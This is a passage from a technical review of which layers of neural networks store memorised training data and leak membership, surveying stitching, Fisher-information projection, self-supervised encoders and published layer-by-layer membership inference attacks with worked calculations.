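The results are consistent with memorisation that uses both the early and late layers. In the truck example, a unit in layer 2 responds to the blotch, and the late layers turn its response into "frog". Clean early layers would remove the response, and clean late layers would not have learned to turn it into "frog". The second result also doesn't show that all the wrong labels are stored in the late layers, because a network that fails to memorise perfectly can still memorise a good deal.

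Gupta and colleagues' result also doesn't conflict with Maini and colleagues' retraining test, because a single layer can be redundant even when the section around it is not. Maini and colleagues replaced one layer, which then adapted to a network that still contained the wrong labels. Gupta and colleagues examined combinations in which a whole section of the network was clean.

The similarity finding needs more caution than the memorisation finding. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025, *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*) showed that networks can be stitched together successfully even if they use completely different information. In one experiment, they joined a network that had learned only to recognise plain colours with one that recognised grey handwritten digits. They trained and tested the connecting layer on coloured squares, with one colour for each digit. The combined network reached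 100% accuracy on these squares, which contained no digits, compared with 99.0% for the original digit network on digits.

A connecting layer can thus map ten groups of colours onto ten groups of digits. Clean and noisy layers that are compatible after stitching may group the images in the same way without containing the same information. Two noisy networks could also pass this test even if they use different details of the truck photograph to produce the same wrong label.

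### Removing weak directions from a layer

Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, removed part of a layer's weights instead of replacing the layer. They chose which part using Fisher information, which measures how strongly a network's output probabilities respond to a small change in its weights, averaged over a set of images. The approach follows research on loss curvature in language models.

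A layer may have thousands of weights, and a small change can raise some and lower others in any combination. Each such combination is a direction. For any layer, there is a set of directions at right angles to each other whose effects on the output simply add up:

change in output ≈ ½ (*λ*₁*d*₁² + *λ*₂*d*₂² + …)

Here *d*₁ is how far the weights move along the first direction, and *λ*₁ is the Fisher information for that direction. A large *λ* means that even a small movement has a noticeable effect on the average image.

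A direction that many images share should have a high value, while one that matters to a single image should have a low value. Suppose moving a layer's weights along an edge-detecting direction has an effect of 1 on each of 50,000 images, while moving them along another direction has an effect of 1 on the truck with the blotch and none on the other images. The average effects are 1 and 0.00002. If memorised information lies along directions like the second, removing the directions with the lowest values should erase it and leave general features intact.

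Bernstein and colleagues trained ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 plus 500 images of random noise, each with a random label. The network learned every label. They then applied a projection to one layer at a time, keeping only the parts of its weights along the strongest directions and setting the rest to zero.

Keeping about 45 directions in the first layer was enough for nearly full accuracy on both the CIFAR-10 training images and new photographs, but the network gave the assigned label to only about 30% of the noise images. In the last layer, accuracy on all three groups rose together as the researchers kept more directions, so no number of directions preserved the photographs' labels while removing those of the noise images.

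One would expect the reverse if a network stored memorised labels separately in its last layer. But the result may reflect the properties of noise images as much as memorisation. Random noise contains patterns that are rare in photographs. Directions that help the first layer respond to these patterns will have low Fisher information when 99% of the images are photographs. Removing these directions could prevent the network from telling noise images apart, even if later layers still contain everything needed to assign the labels.

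Two further results support this reading. Bernstein and colleagues examined which images contributed to each direction in the first layer and found that photographs dominated the strong directions, while noise images were more prominent in the weak ones. In a network trained on photographs with 10% wrong labels, however, correctly labelled and mislabelled photographs contributed in the same proportion from the strongest directions to the weakest.

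The researchers also removed directions chosen for their importance to a single training image. Removing nine directions for one noise image lowered accuracy on all the noise images from 100% to 75.6% but barely affected accuracy on photographs. After removing nine directions for one mislabelled photograph, the network still gave other mislabelled photographs their wrong labels 99.8% of the time. The noise images therefore seem to depend on shared directions, while each mislabelled photograph seems to depend mostly on its own.

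Projection did affect the wrong labels of photographs, but the pattern across layers was less simple. In the first layer, the strongest directions supported correct labels more than wrong ones, but projection did not completely remove the wrong ones. In the second-to-last convolutional layer, the result depended on which images Bernstein and colleagues used to calculate Fisher information. When they used only correctly labelled images, projection weakened many wrong labels, accuracy on new images stayed high, and the network classified some mislabelled photographs correctly. When they used the full training set, projection separated correct from wrong labels less well.

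Projection can therefore separate memorised labels from general features in a late layer, though whether the separation is visible depends partly on the measurement. When the researchers projected all layers at once, the separation was clear with correctly labelled images but not with the full training set. Getting the clearer result therefore requires knowing which labels are correct.

Bernstein and colleagues located memorisation in the middle of a small transformer trained on a task without images. The three-block network had to work out a linear rule from examples in its input and apply it to a new case. Early in training, it could do this for rules that weren't in its training set, but later it memorised the limited set of training rules and became worse at new ones. Each block contains an attention layer, which combines information from different positions, and a fully connected layer.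 Projecting the second block's fully connected layer closed about half the gap to the network's earlier best performance on new rules and reduced accuracy on the memorised ones. Projecting any other layer made the network worse on both new and memorised rules.

These networks were small, and the method ignored interactions between layers. It also set large parts of a layer to zero, although Fisher information describes only the effects of small changes. Bernstein and colleagues warn that the pattern may differ in larger networks.

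### Encoders trained without labels

All the image classifiers so far had labels at their output, which might be why memorisation becomes easier to see in late layers. In *Localizing Memorization in SSL Vision Encoders*, Wang, Dziedzic and colleagues (2024) examined networks trained by self-supervised learning (SSL), which learn from images alone. One such method, SimCLR, trains an encoder to give two altered copies of the same photograph similar representations and to keep different photographs apart.

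Without labels, Feldman's test of correct answers doesn't apply, so Wang and colleagues compared distances. They altered a photograph in two ways, for example by cropping it differently, and measured the distance between the two representations in a given layer. They did this for encoders trained with the photograph and encoders trained without it:

memorisation score = (distance without − distance with) ÷ (distance without + distance with)

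If the copies are 3 units apart in an encoder that did not train on the photograph and 1 unit apart in one that did, the score is (3 − 1) ÷ (3 + 1) = 0.5. A score of 0 means that training on the photograph did not change the distance between the copies.

Late layers can show more memorisation than early layers even when there are no labels to fit. In a ResNet-9 trained with SimCLR on CIFAR-10, the average memorisation score for 100 random training images rose from 0.091 in layer 1 to 0.308 in layer 8. For the 50 most memorised images, it rose from 0.144 to 0.817. Scores also rose with depth in larger networks trained on ImageNet and with other self-supervised methods.

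The score rose gradually from layer 2 to layer 8, with each layer adding between 0.027 and 0.034 and layer 6 adding the most. Layer 1 added 0.091, nearly three times as much as any later layer. This is its full score, because the distance between two copies at the pixels is the same whichever encoder they enter, so the score there is zero. However, the score is a ratio, so equal increases need not mean equal amounts of stored information.

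These scores come only from reading activations, so Wang and colleagues also replaced layers of an encoder trained on CIFAR-10 with the matching layers of one trained on STL-10, another image dataset, and fitted a linear probe to the output. Replacing the layers that had added most to the memorisation score reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 more than replacing other layers did. This shows that those layers were important for recognising CIFAR-10 classes, but not that they stored particular photographs, because the researchers measured average accuracy and not the loss of memorised images.

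Every layer of the self-supervised encoder, including the first, contained units that responded much more strongly to one training image than to the others. Most units throughout the encoder distinguished single images more than classes. In a comparable network trained with labels on CIFAR-100, units in the late layers responded increasingly to whole classes. Labels therefore seem to affect whether units in late layers become specific to single images or to classes.

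The measure for single units has the same weakness as pictures of features, because it does not compare encoders trained with and without an image. Wang and colleagues checked that training a unit further on a single image raised its score. This shows that memorisation can produce a high score, but not that every high score comes from memorisation.

Comparing whole layers avoids this problem and shows that the most memorised images change with depth. Wang and colleagues listed the 100 most memorised images for each layer of the ResNet-9 encoder. Layers 7 and 8 shared 94% of these images, but layers 1 and 8 shared only 16%. Averages for a layer therefore hide differences between images.

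## Membership inference attacks measured layer by layer

Wang and colleagues could compare encoders trained with and without a particular photograph, but an attacker trying to determine whether an example was in the training data usually has only one trained network. Researchers who attacked one layer at a time mostly found that membership is easiest to detect at or near the output. They disagree about how much easier it is there, and about whether the earlier layers provide any additional information.

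### Reading activations and gradients

Several later studies reuse a white-box attack that Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr (2018) designed in *Comprehensive Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning*. The attacker knows that some records are members and that others are not. The attacker runs these records through the network, collects one layer's activations, and trains a second network, the attack classifier, to tell the two groups apart. The classifier then guesses whether other records are members.

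The classifier can also work on gradients, which show how a training step on the record would change a layer's weights. Training pushes the gradients of members towards zero, so a record that would hardly change the weights is more likely to be a member. With the usual loss, the gradient for the readout weight between unit *j* and class *k* is

gradient = (*pₖ* − *yₖ*) × *hⱼ*

Here *pₖ* is the network's probability for class *k*, *yₖ* is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others, and *hⱼ* is the unit's activation. Suppose a network gives "ship" a probability of 0.999 for a photograph it trained on and 0.95 for a new one. If a unit has an activation of 2 for both, its gradients for "ship" are −0.002 and −0.1, a fifty-fold difference.

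Backpropagation computes an earlier layer's gradient by passing the error *pₖ* − *yₖ* back through the weights of the later layers, so every layer's gradient contains information about the output. An attack on an early layer's gradients can therefore succeed even if the layer's activations don't reveal membership.

Nasr and colleagues attacked an AlexNet that someone else had trained on CIFAR-100. The network had five convolutional layers and one fully connected layer. They tested the attack on 5,000 members and 5,000 non-members of the training set, so random guessing would be 50% accurate.

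| Layer attacked | Accuracy from activations | Accuracy from gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Last | 74.6% | 75.1% |
| Second to last | 74.1% | 74.6% |
| Third to last | 72.9% | 73.5% |
| Fourth to last | Not reported | 72.6% |
| All the layers above combined | 74.6% | 75.15% |

Accuracy rises slightly towards the output in both columns, with membership advantage increasing from 0.46 to 0.49 for activations and from 0.45 to 0.50 for gradients. With 10,000 test records, each accuracy has a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points, nearly as large as the gap between the last two layers. The figures also come from a single trained network, and the table omits the first two of its six layers. The table is therefore evidence of small differences among AlexNet's later layers, but it can't be used to compare early and late layers.

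Combining layers added almost nothing to the attack's accuracy, which was only 75.18% even with the activations and gradients of every layer. Nasr and colleagues conclude that the output already contains the membership information that the earlier activations leak.

But the attack missed some membership information, even at the output. A cruder attack guesses "member" whenever the network classifies a record correctly. This AlexNet correctly classified 99% of its training images and 44% of new ones, so the cruder attack would flag those same shares of members and non-members. Its advantage would be 0.55 and its accuracy 77.5%, higher than any figure in the table. The table's accuracies therefore show how much the attack's classifier extracted from each layer, which may be less than the layer contains.

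Gradients mattered much more for DenseNet, a network that classified 82% of new CIFAR-100 images correctly. Nasr and colleagues report the accuracy of the attack on its outputs as 54.5% in their introduction but 67.7% in their table of results. With gradients, the attack reached 74.3%, which raised its advantage from 0.09 to 0.49 by the lower output figure, or from 0.35 to 0.49 by the higher one. This gain from white-box access came from the gradients, since using the hidden layers' activations gave the same 67.7% accuracy as using the output alone.

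### Attacks on every layer

Mazzone, Everts and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Privacy Attacks in the Gray-Box Setting to Enhance Collaborative Learning Schemes*, filled the gap left by the AlexNet experiment. In their gray-box setting, an attacker sees some layers of a network but not others. They ran Nasr's attack on each layer separately in several networks, including one trained on Purchase100, a set of shopping records that list which of 600 products each customer bought. The network assigns each customer to one of 100 groups with similar purchases.

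Attack accuracy generally increased with depth, and the last layer stood out from all the others. These are the results for the outputs of the last two layers:

| Training data | Layer | Attack accuracy | Membership advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase100 | Second to last | 55.12% | 0.10 |
| Purchase100 | Last | 90.10% | 0.80 |
| MNIST | Second to last | 50.81% | 0.02 |
| MNIST | Last | 64.49% | 0.29 |

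In the last step, advantage rose almost eightfold on Purchase100 and almost eighteenfold on MNIST. These ratios are large partly because the starting values are close to zero. The absolute increase was much larger on Purchase100 than on MNIST.

Mazzone and colleagues deliberately reduced some of their training sets to make the networks vulnerable, and the 90.10% is best read as a result for such a network. A network with few training records can overfit them more easily, which gives an attacker more to detect. Nasr's attack reached only 67.6% on the outputs of a Purchase100 network with the same hidden layers and 20,000 training records. The two networks also used different training methods, so training-set size may not be the only reason for the difference. But when Leino and Fredrikson (2019) varied the size alone in *Stolen Memories*, their attack similarly became weaker as they trained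 on more of Adult, a set of 48,841 personal records. Its advantage was below 0.04 on the full set.

The gaps between the last two layers are hard to reconcile. The second-to-last layer was half a percentage point behind the last in AlexNet, but 35 points behind in the Purchase100 network. Even there, the second-to-last layer contains all the information in the final output, since an attacker who knows the last layer's weights can compute that output from it.

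The information may be harder to find one layer earlier. At the output, an attack classifier only needs to compare the probabilities with the label. At the layer before, it has to learn which combinations of 128 activations produce a confident answer for each of 100 classes. It learns this from records whose membership the attacker already knows, and a small training set may provide too few. Neither study varied the number of known records separately for each layer, so this explanation remains a guess.

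More recent measurements show a gradual rise instead of a jump. Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Membership Inference in Intermediate Representations with Differentially Private Training*, needed to know which layers to protect most during training, so they attacked the activations of convolutional layers at several depths. For three networks trained without privacy protection, they found these accuracies:

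| Network and images | First layer | Intermediate layer | Deepest layer tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 52.1% | 61.5% (layer 10) | 66.1% (layer 17) |
| VGG-16, CelebA (photographs of faces) | 63.3% | 70.9% (layer 10) | 72.4% (layer 13) |
| 12-layer network, CIFAR-10 | 59.6% | 68.3% (layer 5) | 73.1% (layer 8) |

This is better evidence for the claim about membership than the AlexNet table, because it includes first layers and the same order appears in three networks. It also shows that early layers can reveal membership, though how much varies by network. The attack on the first layer had an advantage of 0.27 in VGG-16, more than half the 0.45 at layer 13, but only 0.04 in ResNet-18.

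### Leakage during training

Mazzone and colleagues also attacked the MNIST network every ten epochs during training. Attack accuracy rose over time, especially in the later layers, but was not clearly above chance until epoch 90.

Nasr's team found a similar dependence on training time in federated learning, where several parties train a shared network by exchanging weight updates instead of their data. An attacker running the central server can watch these updates. On AlexNet, the attack was 57.4% accurate when the attacker saw five updates from epochs 5 to 25, and 85.1% with five from epochs 100 to 300. A layer's leakage therefore depends partly on how long the network has trained, so comparisons between networks stopped at different points can be misleading.

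### Hiding only the last layer

If the last layer leaks most, hiding it should stop much of the leakage. Mazzone and colleagues tested this with homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Three parties trained a small MNIST network together, keeping the last layer's weights encrypted throughout. The attacker controlled two of the three parties and based the attack on gradients.

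Encrypting the last layer reduced attack accuracy from 73.21% to 54.17%, and advantage from 0.46 to 0.08. Training took about 727 hours, compared with 2,233 hours when the whole network was encrypted. Since little leaked before epoch 90, the parties could save more time by encrypting nothing until then.

The experiment was tiny. Each party had 30 images, and training took about a minute without encryption. The finished network classified only 48.7% of new images correctly. The result supports the idea that this attack depends on the last layer, but it doesn't show that hiding one layer would protect a large, well-trained network. An attacker might also find a better way to use the layers that remain visible.

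Other privacy attacks depend on different layers. In some reconstruction attacks, the attacker starts with a made-up input and adjusts it until the network's response matches the one the attacker wants. This requires access to the first layer, because the attacker must compute how the loss changes with the input. Mazzone and colleagues argue that hiding this layer blocks the attacks of this type that they considered, but they do not rule out that others could work.

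They found no consistent pattern for property inference, which tries to discover something about the training data that is unrelated to the task. Their network classified faces by gender, and the attacker tried to tell whether a batch of 32 photographs showed Black people, using the gradients of one layer at a time. The researchers trained the network four times:

| Training run | Convolutional layer 1 | Convolutional layer 2 | Convolutional layer 3 | Fully connected layer 1 | Fully connected layer 2 |
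|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.9% | 81.4% | 88.1% | 95.1% | 81.7% |
| 2 | 60.3% | 74.3% | 72.0% | 53.2% | 56.1% |
| 3 | 63.3% | 69.6% | 79.1% | 66.3% | 55.9% |
| 4 | 86.7% | 93.4% | 91.8% | 99.9% | 96.0% |

The first fully connected layer gave almost perfect results in run 4 but was close to chance in run 2. Across the four runs, three different layers gave the best results. On a second dataset, of handwritten letters, the attack did no better than chance at any layer. Any of these runs alone could have led to a confident but wrong claim about which layer leaks properties. Membership attacks gave a steadier pattern, but the AlexNet results come from a single network, so they deserve some of the same caution.

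### When combining layers helps

In the experiments with Nasr's attack, adding earlier layers to the last one gained almost nothing. Mazzone and colleagues found, for example, that attacking layers 1, 3 and 4 together had no significant advantage over attacking layer 4 alone. Leino and Fredrikson found the opposite with a different kind of attack.

Their attack looks for features that a network relies on more than it should. In one example, the training data for a face-recognition network included a photograph of Tony Blair, the former British prime minister, against a distinctive pink background. The network relied mostly on his face to identify him in new photographs, but on the background in the training photograph. It identified him correctly in both cases, so its answer alone would not have shown which photograph it was trained on.

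To detect this at the last layer, the attacker keeps the network's other layers and trains a new readout on different photographs from the same population. The new readout, called a proxy, has had no reason to associate pink backgrounds with Blair. For a photograph labelled "Blair", the attacker then compares the two readouts:

membership probability = σ(Σ (*wⱼ* − *w̃ⱼ*)*hⱼ* + *b* − *b̃*)

Here *wⱼ* and *w̃ⱼ* are the weights from unit *j* to "Blair" in the original readout and the proxy, *hⱼ* is the unit's activation, and *b* and *b̃* are constants that the readouts add to their sums. The function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)) turns any number into a probability.

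Suppose one unit responds to Blair's face and another to a pink background. The face unit has an activation of 3 and weights of 1.5 and 1.4, which adds 0.3 to the sum. The background unit has an activation of 2 and weights of 2.0 and 0.5, which adds 3.0. If the constants are equal, the total is 3.3 and the estimated probability of membership is 0.96. For a different picture of Blair that lacks the pink background, the total is 0.3 and the probability is 0.57.

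For an earlier layer, the attacker keeps the original network up to that layer and trains new versions of all the layers after it. The weights in the formula no longer apply, because several layers lie between the unit and the answer. Leino and Fredrikson replace each weight with the unit's influence, which is the average rate at which the answer changes as the layer's activations grow from zero to their actual values. Another small network then combines the probabilities from all the layers into one guess. Unlike Nasr's attacker, this one doesn't need any records known to be members.

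Leino and Fredrikson tested the attack on LeNet, a small network with two convolutional layers, trained on four image datasets. The combined attack clearly beat the attack on any single layer for all four datasets. On MNIST, its advantage was greater than the sum of the single-layer advantages. They conclude that every layer contributes to the leakage.

The comparison somewhat favours the combined attack, because the single-layer attacks guessed "member" whenever the probability exceeded one half, while the combining network learned from examples how to use the probabilities. A single-layer attack that gave members a probability of 0.4 and non-members 0.3 would never guess "member", but the combining network could still use the difference. Some of the combined attack's gain may therefore come from better thresholds.

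Leino and Fredrikson's results also do not directly contradict the studies that gained nothing from combining layers. Nasr's attack reads each layer's activations and gradients, whereas Leino and Fredrikson's examines how the rest of the network uses a layer's features and compares this with newly trained layers. At layer 1, it therefore tests layers 2 onwards as much as layer 1 itself. The results show that comparisons made at several depths can provide useful evidence, but not how much of the leakage comes from each layer's weights.

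### What average accuracy hides

All the layer-by-layer figures so far are average accuracies or advantages. Carlini, Chien and colleagues show in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021) that such averages can hide serious leaks or make an attack look more dangerous than it is.

Carlini and colleagues tested a simple attack, which guesses that an image was in the training set if its loss is low, on a CIFAR-10 network with 92% accuracy on new images. The attack was right 60% of the time overall, but only 48% of the time on the 1% of images with the lowest losses, which it rated most likely to be members of the training set. None of the 1% of images with the highest losses were members. The attack's average accuracy came from recognising images that were not in the training set, which threatens privacy much less than recognising those that were.

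"Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles" therefore recommends judging attacks by their true positive rate at a very low false positive rate. The next table compares three attacks on this measure and on average accuracy. One attack makes confident guesses only about the 10% of images that are most unusual. LiRA, the paper's own attack, trains many networks, some with a given record and some without it, and checks which group's confidence in the record's label is closer to that of the attacked network.

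| Attack | CIFAR-10: average accuracy | CIFAR-10: members found at a 0.1% false positive rate | CIFAR-100: average accuracy | CIFAR-100: members found at a 0.1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low loss | 59.4% | 0.0% | 78.0% | 0.0% |
| Unusual images only | 53.5% | 2.2% | 54.5% | 4.7% |
| LiRA | 63.8% | 8.4% | 82.6% | 27.6% |

On CIFAR-100, the low-loss attack beats the attack on unusual images by more than 23 points in average accuracy, but it identifies no members at the strict threshold.

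Average accuracy can rank layers in the wrong order, just as it can with attacks. The 50.81% at the second-to-last layer of the MNIST network corresponds to an advantage of 0.016. The attack might do slightly better than chance on every record, or it might identify 1.6% of the members with certainty and do no better than chance on the rest. The second case would be a serious leak from a layer that looks almost safe in the table. One would also expect this case if a few units responded to particular training images, like the unit in layer 2 that responds to the blotch on the mislabelled truck.

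Different layers might also expose different people. Wang and colleagues found that the first and last layers of their encoder shared only 16% of their 100 most memorised images. An attack on the first layer could therefore identify some records that an attack on the last layer would miss, even if it identified fewer overall.

Ye, Maddi and colleagues (2021) explain in *Enhanced Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* that the usual test cannot measure the risk to one record, because it draws a new record each time and averages over all of them. To measure that risk, a researcher has to keep the record fixed and attack many networks, some trained with it and some without. Repeating this at every layer would show which records' membership each layer reveals.

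The stricter measure has become common for whole models. *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* (2025) defines privacy risk by the true positive rate at a low false positive rate. It notes that this fits recent guidance from the British regulator and the European data protection standard for singling out individuals, which is based on what is "reasonably likely". Layer-by-layer studies have been slower to adopt the measure, and Meng and colleagues still reported average accuracies in 2026.

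In *LeakBoost* (Kravchik Taub, Grabovski and colleagues, 2026), the attacker starts with an image of random noise and adjusts its pixels until it produces nearly the same activations in a chosen layer as the record being tested. The attacker then gives this image, instead of the record, to an existing membership attack. The method works best with an attack that examines gradients. At a 1% false positive rate, it identified more than ten times as many members as strong existing attacks did. Leakage was strongest when the attacker matched the activations of deeper layers.

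This is evidence that late layers also matter when false alarms are rare, though the 1% false-alarm rate here is ten times the rate in the table above. But the attacker uses the chosen layer only to make the artificial image. The gradient attack that follows can use other parts of the network, so the membership information may not have come from the chosen layer alone.

*Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining* (2026) scores each record's vulnerability using the last layer of a single trained network. In seven of eight combinations of dataset and network, these scores were better than losses or gradient sizes at finding the records that LiRA rates as most vulnerable. The last layer is therefore enough to find many of the records most exposed at the output. The paper acknowledges that its scores overlook what earlier layers learn. The comparison with LiRA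 could not show what the scores miss as a result, because LiRA uses only the network's output and would also miss a record that stands out only in an early layer.

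## Why late layers should leak more, and where the explanations fall short

In most of the layer-by-layer attacks, membership was easiest to detect at or near the output. One likely reason is that the loss depends directly on the output, and on earlier layers only through it. Training therefore has to bring a member's output close to its label, but it can leave the member's early activations much like those of a new image.

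### The gradient of the readout

The readout's gradient shows how strong this effect can be. Written in terms of the class scores that the readout computes from a representation *h*, the loss is

loss = −(score of the labelled class) + ln(sum of e^score over all classes)

If the score of class *k* rises slightly, the second term rises at the rate *pₖ*, the probability of that class. The first term falls at the rate 1 if *k* is the labelled class and otherwise stays the same. The loss therefore changes at the rate *pₖ* − *yₖ*, the same error as in Nasr's gradient attack. The weight from unit *j* to class *k* changes the score at the rate *hⱼ*, so its gradient is the product of the two rates. The gradients of all the readout's weights form a table with a row for each class and a column for each unit:

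readout gradient = (*p* − *y*)*h*ᵀ

The norm of a list or table of numbers is the square root of the sum of their squares. Because every entry here is an error multiplied by an activation, the norm splits into two factors:

‖readout gradient‖ = ‖*p* − *y*‖ × ‖*h*‖

Here are two invented images in a network with three classes. Both representations have a norm of 10, and the labelled class comes first.

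| | Member | Non-member |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.70, 0.15, 0.15 |
| Errors, *p* − *y* | −0.02, 0.01, 0.01 | −0.30, 0.15, 0.15 |
| Norm of the errors | 0.0245 | 0.367 |
| Norm of the readout gradient | 0.245 | 3.67 |
| Loss | 0.020 | 0.357 |

The non-member's gradient is 15 times as large as the member's, but its loss is about 18 times as large, so an attacker who sees only the output could tell the two apart just as well. With three classes, the norm of the errors is always between 1.22 and 1.41 times one minus the probability assigned to the labelled class, so an attacker learns little from it beyond the loss. *Biased Importance Sampling for Deep Neural Network Training* (2017) proves the related result that the most common losses rank examples in the same order as the norms of their gradients with respect to the network's output.

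The norm of the representation is the only factor that an attacker cannot calculate from the probabilities and the label, so it may contain some extra information. *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild* (2021) similarly splits the last layer's gradient to detect images unlike the training data, and attributes the method's success to combining both factors. But members and non-members come from the same population, so their representations need not differ in norm.

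In practice, gradient norms identify members slightly better than losses do. *ImpMIA* (Golbari, Wasserman and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on ResNet-18, using the gradient of the whole network. It reported the AUC, which is the chance that an attack ranks a random member above a random non-member, and is 0.5 for guessing. Gradient norms scored 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.93 on CIFAR-100, against 0.76 and 0.89 for a threshold on the loss. Some of the non-members came from other image collections, so part of the gain may come from recognising unfamiliar images.

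The DenseNet result is harder to explain, because gradients improved Nasr's attack on it far more than this calculation suggests. The form of the data may have contributed, since an attack classifier can easily miss the difference between probabilities of 0.999 and 0.9999, while the corresponding errors, 0.001 and 0.0001, differ tenfold.

### What happens to the signal in earlier layers

Backpropagation carries the output errors back to the earlier layers. Katharopoulos and Fleuret (2018), in *Not All Samples Are Created Equal*, write the gradient of layer *l* in a form like this:

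gradient of layer *l* = (*Bₗ*(*p* − *y*)) *a*ᵀ

Here *a* is the list of activations entering the layer, and *Bₗ* is a table of numbers that describes how the errors pass back through the later layers. For the readout, *Bₗ* leaves the errors unchanged and *a* is *h*, so the formula reduces to the earlier one.

Suppose that *Bₗ* shrinks the errors of both images in the example to a tenth of their size. If the activations entering the layer have equal norms, the non-member's gradient is still 15 times as large as the member's. If *Bₗ* instead shrinks the non-member's errors to a tenth but the member's only to three tenths, the ratio falls to 5. So the signal weakens when the later layers shrink the member's errors less than the non-member's, not simply because gradients become smaller.

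*Leveraging Gradients for Unsupervised Accuracy Estimation under Distribution Shift* (2024) suggests that gradients may lose information as they weaken on their way back to the early layers. However, the paper studies how to detect changes in the data, not membership, and uniform weakening would not remove information about either.

Katharopoulos and Fleuret expected the other factors to vary little between images, because common ways of choosing the starting weights and normalising activations keep them similar. They tested this on a wide residual network trained on CIFAR-100, as part of a search for a way to choose useful training images with little computation. The norm of the output errors was almost perfectly correlated with the norm of the whole network's gradient. They also used the output errors and the loss separately to decide how often to select each image, and compared the results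 with selection based on the full gradient. The sum of squared differences was 0.002 for the output errors and 0.017 for the loss.

This helps explain why gradient attacks on AlexNet's earlier layers did only slightly worse than those on its last layer. But the experiment combined all the layers into one norm and did not compare members with non-members, so the signal could still be much weaker in layer 1. The argument also applies only to gradients. Layer 2's activations do not contain the output errors, so their distance from the loss is a better reason to expect them to reveal less than the output does.

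### Features that many images share

Another reason, according to Nasr and colleagues, is that early layers extract simple features and so generalise better than late ones. If thousands of photographs help train an edge detector, no single photograph should leave much of a trace in it. Stephenson and colleagues develop a mathematical version of this idea for mislabelled images.

They began with the two terms of the loss. Only the first depends on the label, so the gradient also has a label-dependent and a label-independent part. For the readout weight from unit *j* to class *k*, these are

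label-dependent part = −average of *yₖ*(*hⱼ* − *h̄ⱼ*)

label-independent part = average of *pₖ*(*hⱼ* − *h̄ⱼ*)

The averages cover all the training images, and *h̄ⱼ* is the unit's average activation. The two parts add up to the full gradient if every class is equally common among the labels and the network gives every class the same average probability.

At the start of training, the network gives all classes nearly the same probability. The label-independent part is then close to zero, because deviations from an average cancel out. The label-dependent part drives learning, and it differs greatly between examples with correct and wrong labels.

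Suppose a unit has an activation of 2 on trucks and 0 on everything else, and a tenth of all images show trucks. The unit's average activation is 0.2, so its activation is 1.8 above average on a truck and 0.2 below average on any other image. A hundred trucks labelled "truck" add 180 to the sum for "truck". A hundred randomly chosen images labelled "frog" include about ten trucks, so they add about 10 × 1.8 − 90 × 0.2 = 0 to the sum for "frog".

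The cancellation is not exact, because the random images may include seven trucks or thirteen. The remainder is typically about 6, compared with 180 for the correctly labelled trucks. With 10,000 images in each group, it is about 60, compared with 18,000. Wrong labels therefore have relatively little influence at first, especially in a large dataset.

Measurements on VGG-16 agreed with this analysis. Early in training, the label-dependent gradient was much larger for correctly labelled images than for mislabelled ones, while the label-independent gradient was about equal for the two groups. By the end of training, both parts had grown, and they cancelled each other.

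This explains why networks learn the true classes before they memorise wrong labels, but not why the wrong labels should become readable only in late layers. The formula for an earlier layer also includes how sensitive the class scores are to that layer's units. While the weights are small and random, this sensitivity is nearly the same for every image, so wrong labels cancel out in layer 1 just as they do in the readout. The calculation no longer applies once the weights have moved far from their starting values, which is when the network memorises the labels.

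The explanation would work if the early layers had finished learning by then, but the rewinding experiment on the same type of network found that their weights took longer to settle than those of late layers. Stephenson and colleagues considered vanishing gradients, a problem in which gradients become tiny in early layers. They found that these gradients remained substantial until well after memorisation, so the early layers were still receiving a training signal. They left open why layers with gradients of similar size behave so differently, and why the change with depth is so abrupt.

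The cancellation also does not apply to correctly labelled members. The photograph of the ship seen from the side pushes the weights in much the same direction as photographs of other ships do. Its contribution adds to theirs, which may make it hard for an attacker to detect.

### Room to memorise

Nasr and colleagues also argue that later layers have more capacity and can therefore store unnecessary details of the training data. Their own network for Purchase100, the set of shopping records, contradicts the premise. It takes 600 inputs and has these layers:

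| Layer | Units | Weights | Share of all weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | 614,400 | 46.7% |
| 2 | 512 | 524,288 | 39.9% |
| 3 | 256 | 131,072 | 10.0% |
| 4 | 128 | 32,768 | 2.5% |
| 5 (readout) | 100 | 12,800 | 1.0% |

When Mazzone and colleagues attacked a network with the same hidden layers, the last layer leaked far more than any other, although it had only 1% of the weights.

ResNets also have small readouts. The ResNet in Nasr's experiments has 1.7 million weights. ResNets of this size for CIFAR usually reduce each image to 64 numbers before the readout, so a readout for 100 classes has 6,400 weights, or about 0.4% of the total.

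The premise that later layers have more weights is more accurate for convolutional layers. In ResNet-18, a typical layer in the first group has 36,864 weights and one in the last group has about 2.4 million. Leakage could rise through these layers because they get larger or because they are closer to the output. To separate the two causes, researchers would have to widen the early layers, narrow the late ones and repeat the attacks.

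Some evidence suggests that the capacity of the whole network affects how much it leaks. DenseNet has 25.62 million weights, 15 times as many as the ResNet, and Nasr's gradient attack did much better on it even though the two networks generalised about equally well. The gradient norms of members and non-members also overlapped less in DenseNet. But these are only two networks, with different designs, and the comparison does not show which layers used the extra capacity to memorise.

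### What a late activation can add

An attacker who knows the weights between an early layer and a late one can calculate the late activations from the early ones, so the early activations give that attacker at least as much information.

This is an example of the data processing inequality, a rule of information theory that says processing data cannot add information about its source. Farokhi and Kaafar (2020), in *Modelling and Quantifying Membership Information Leakage in Machine Learning*, apply the rule to membership. They measure leakage as mutual information: how much knowing the trained weights reduces an attacker's uncertainty about whether a given record is a member. If members and non-members are equally common, it ranges from 0 bits, when the weights reveal nothing, to 1 bit, when they settle the question. For a known record, the rule gives

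information from the network's output ≤ information from its weights

White-box access is therefore always at least as informative as black-box access, though the inequality does not say by how much.

It also does not rank the layers by how much they leak to an attacker who sees activations but not weights. A photograph's pixels are the same whether or not it was in the training set, so any trace of membership in its activations must come from the trained weights. Activations at layer 5 depend on the weights of five layers, compared with two at layer 2.

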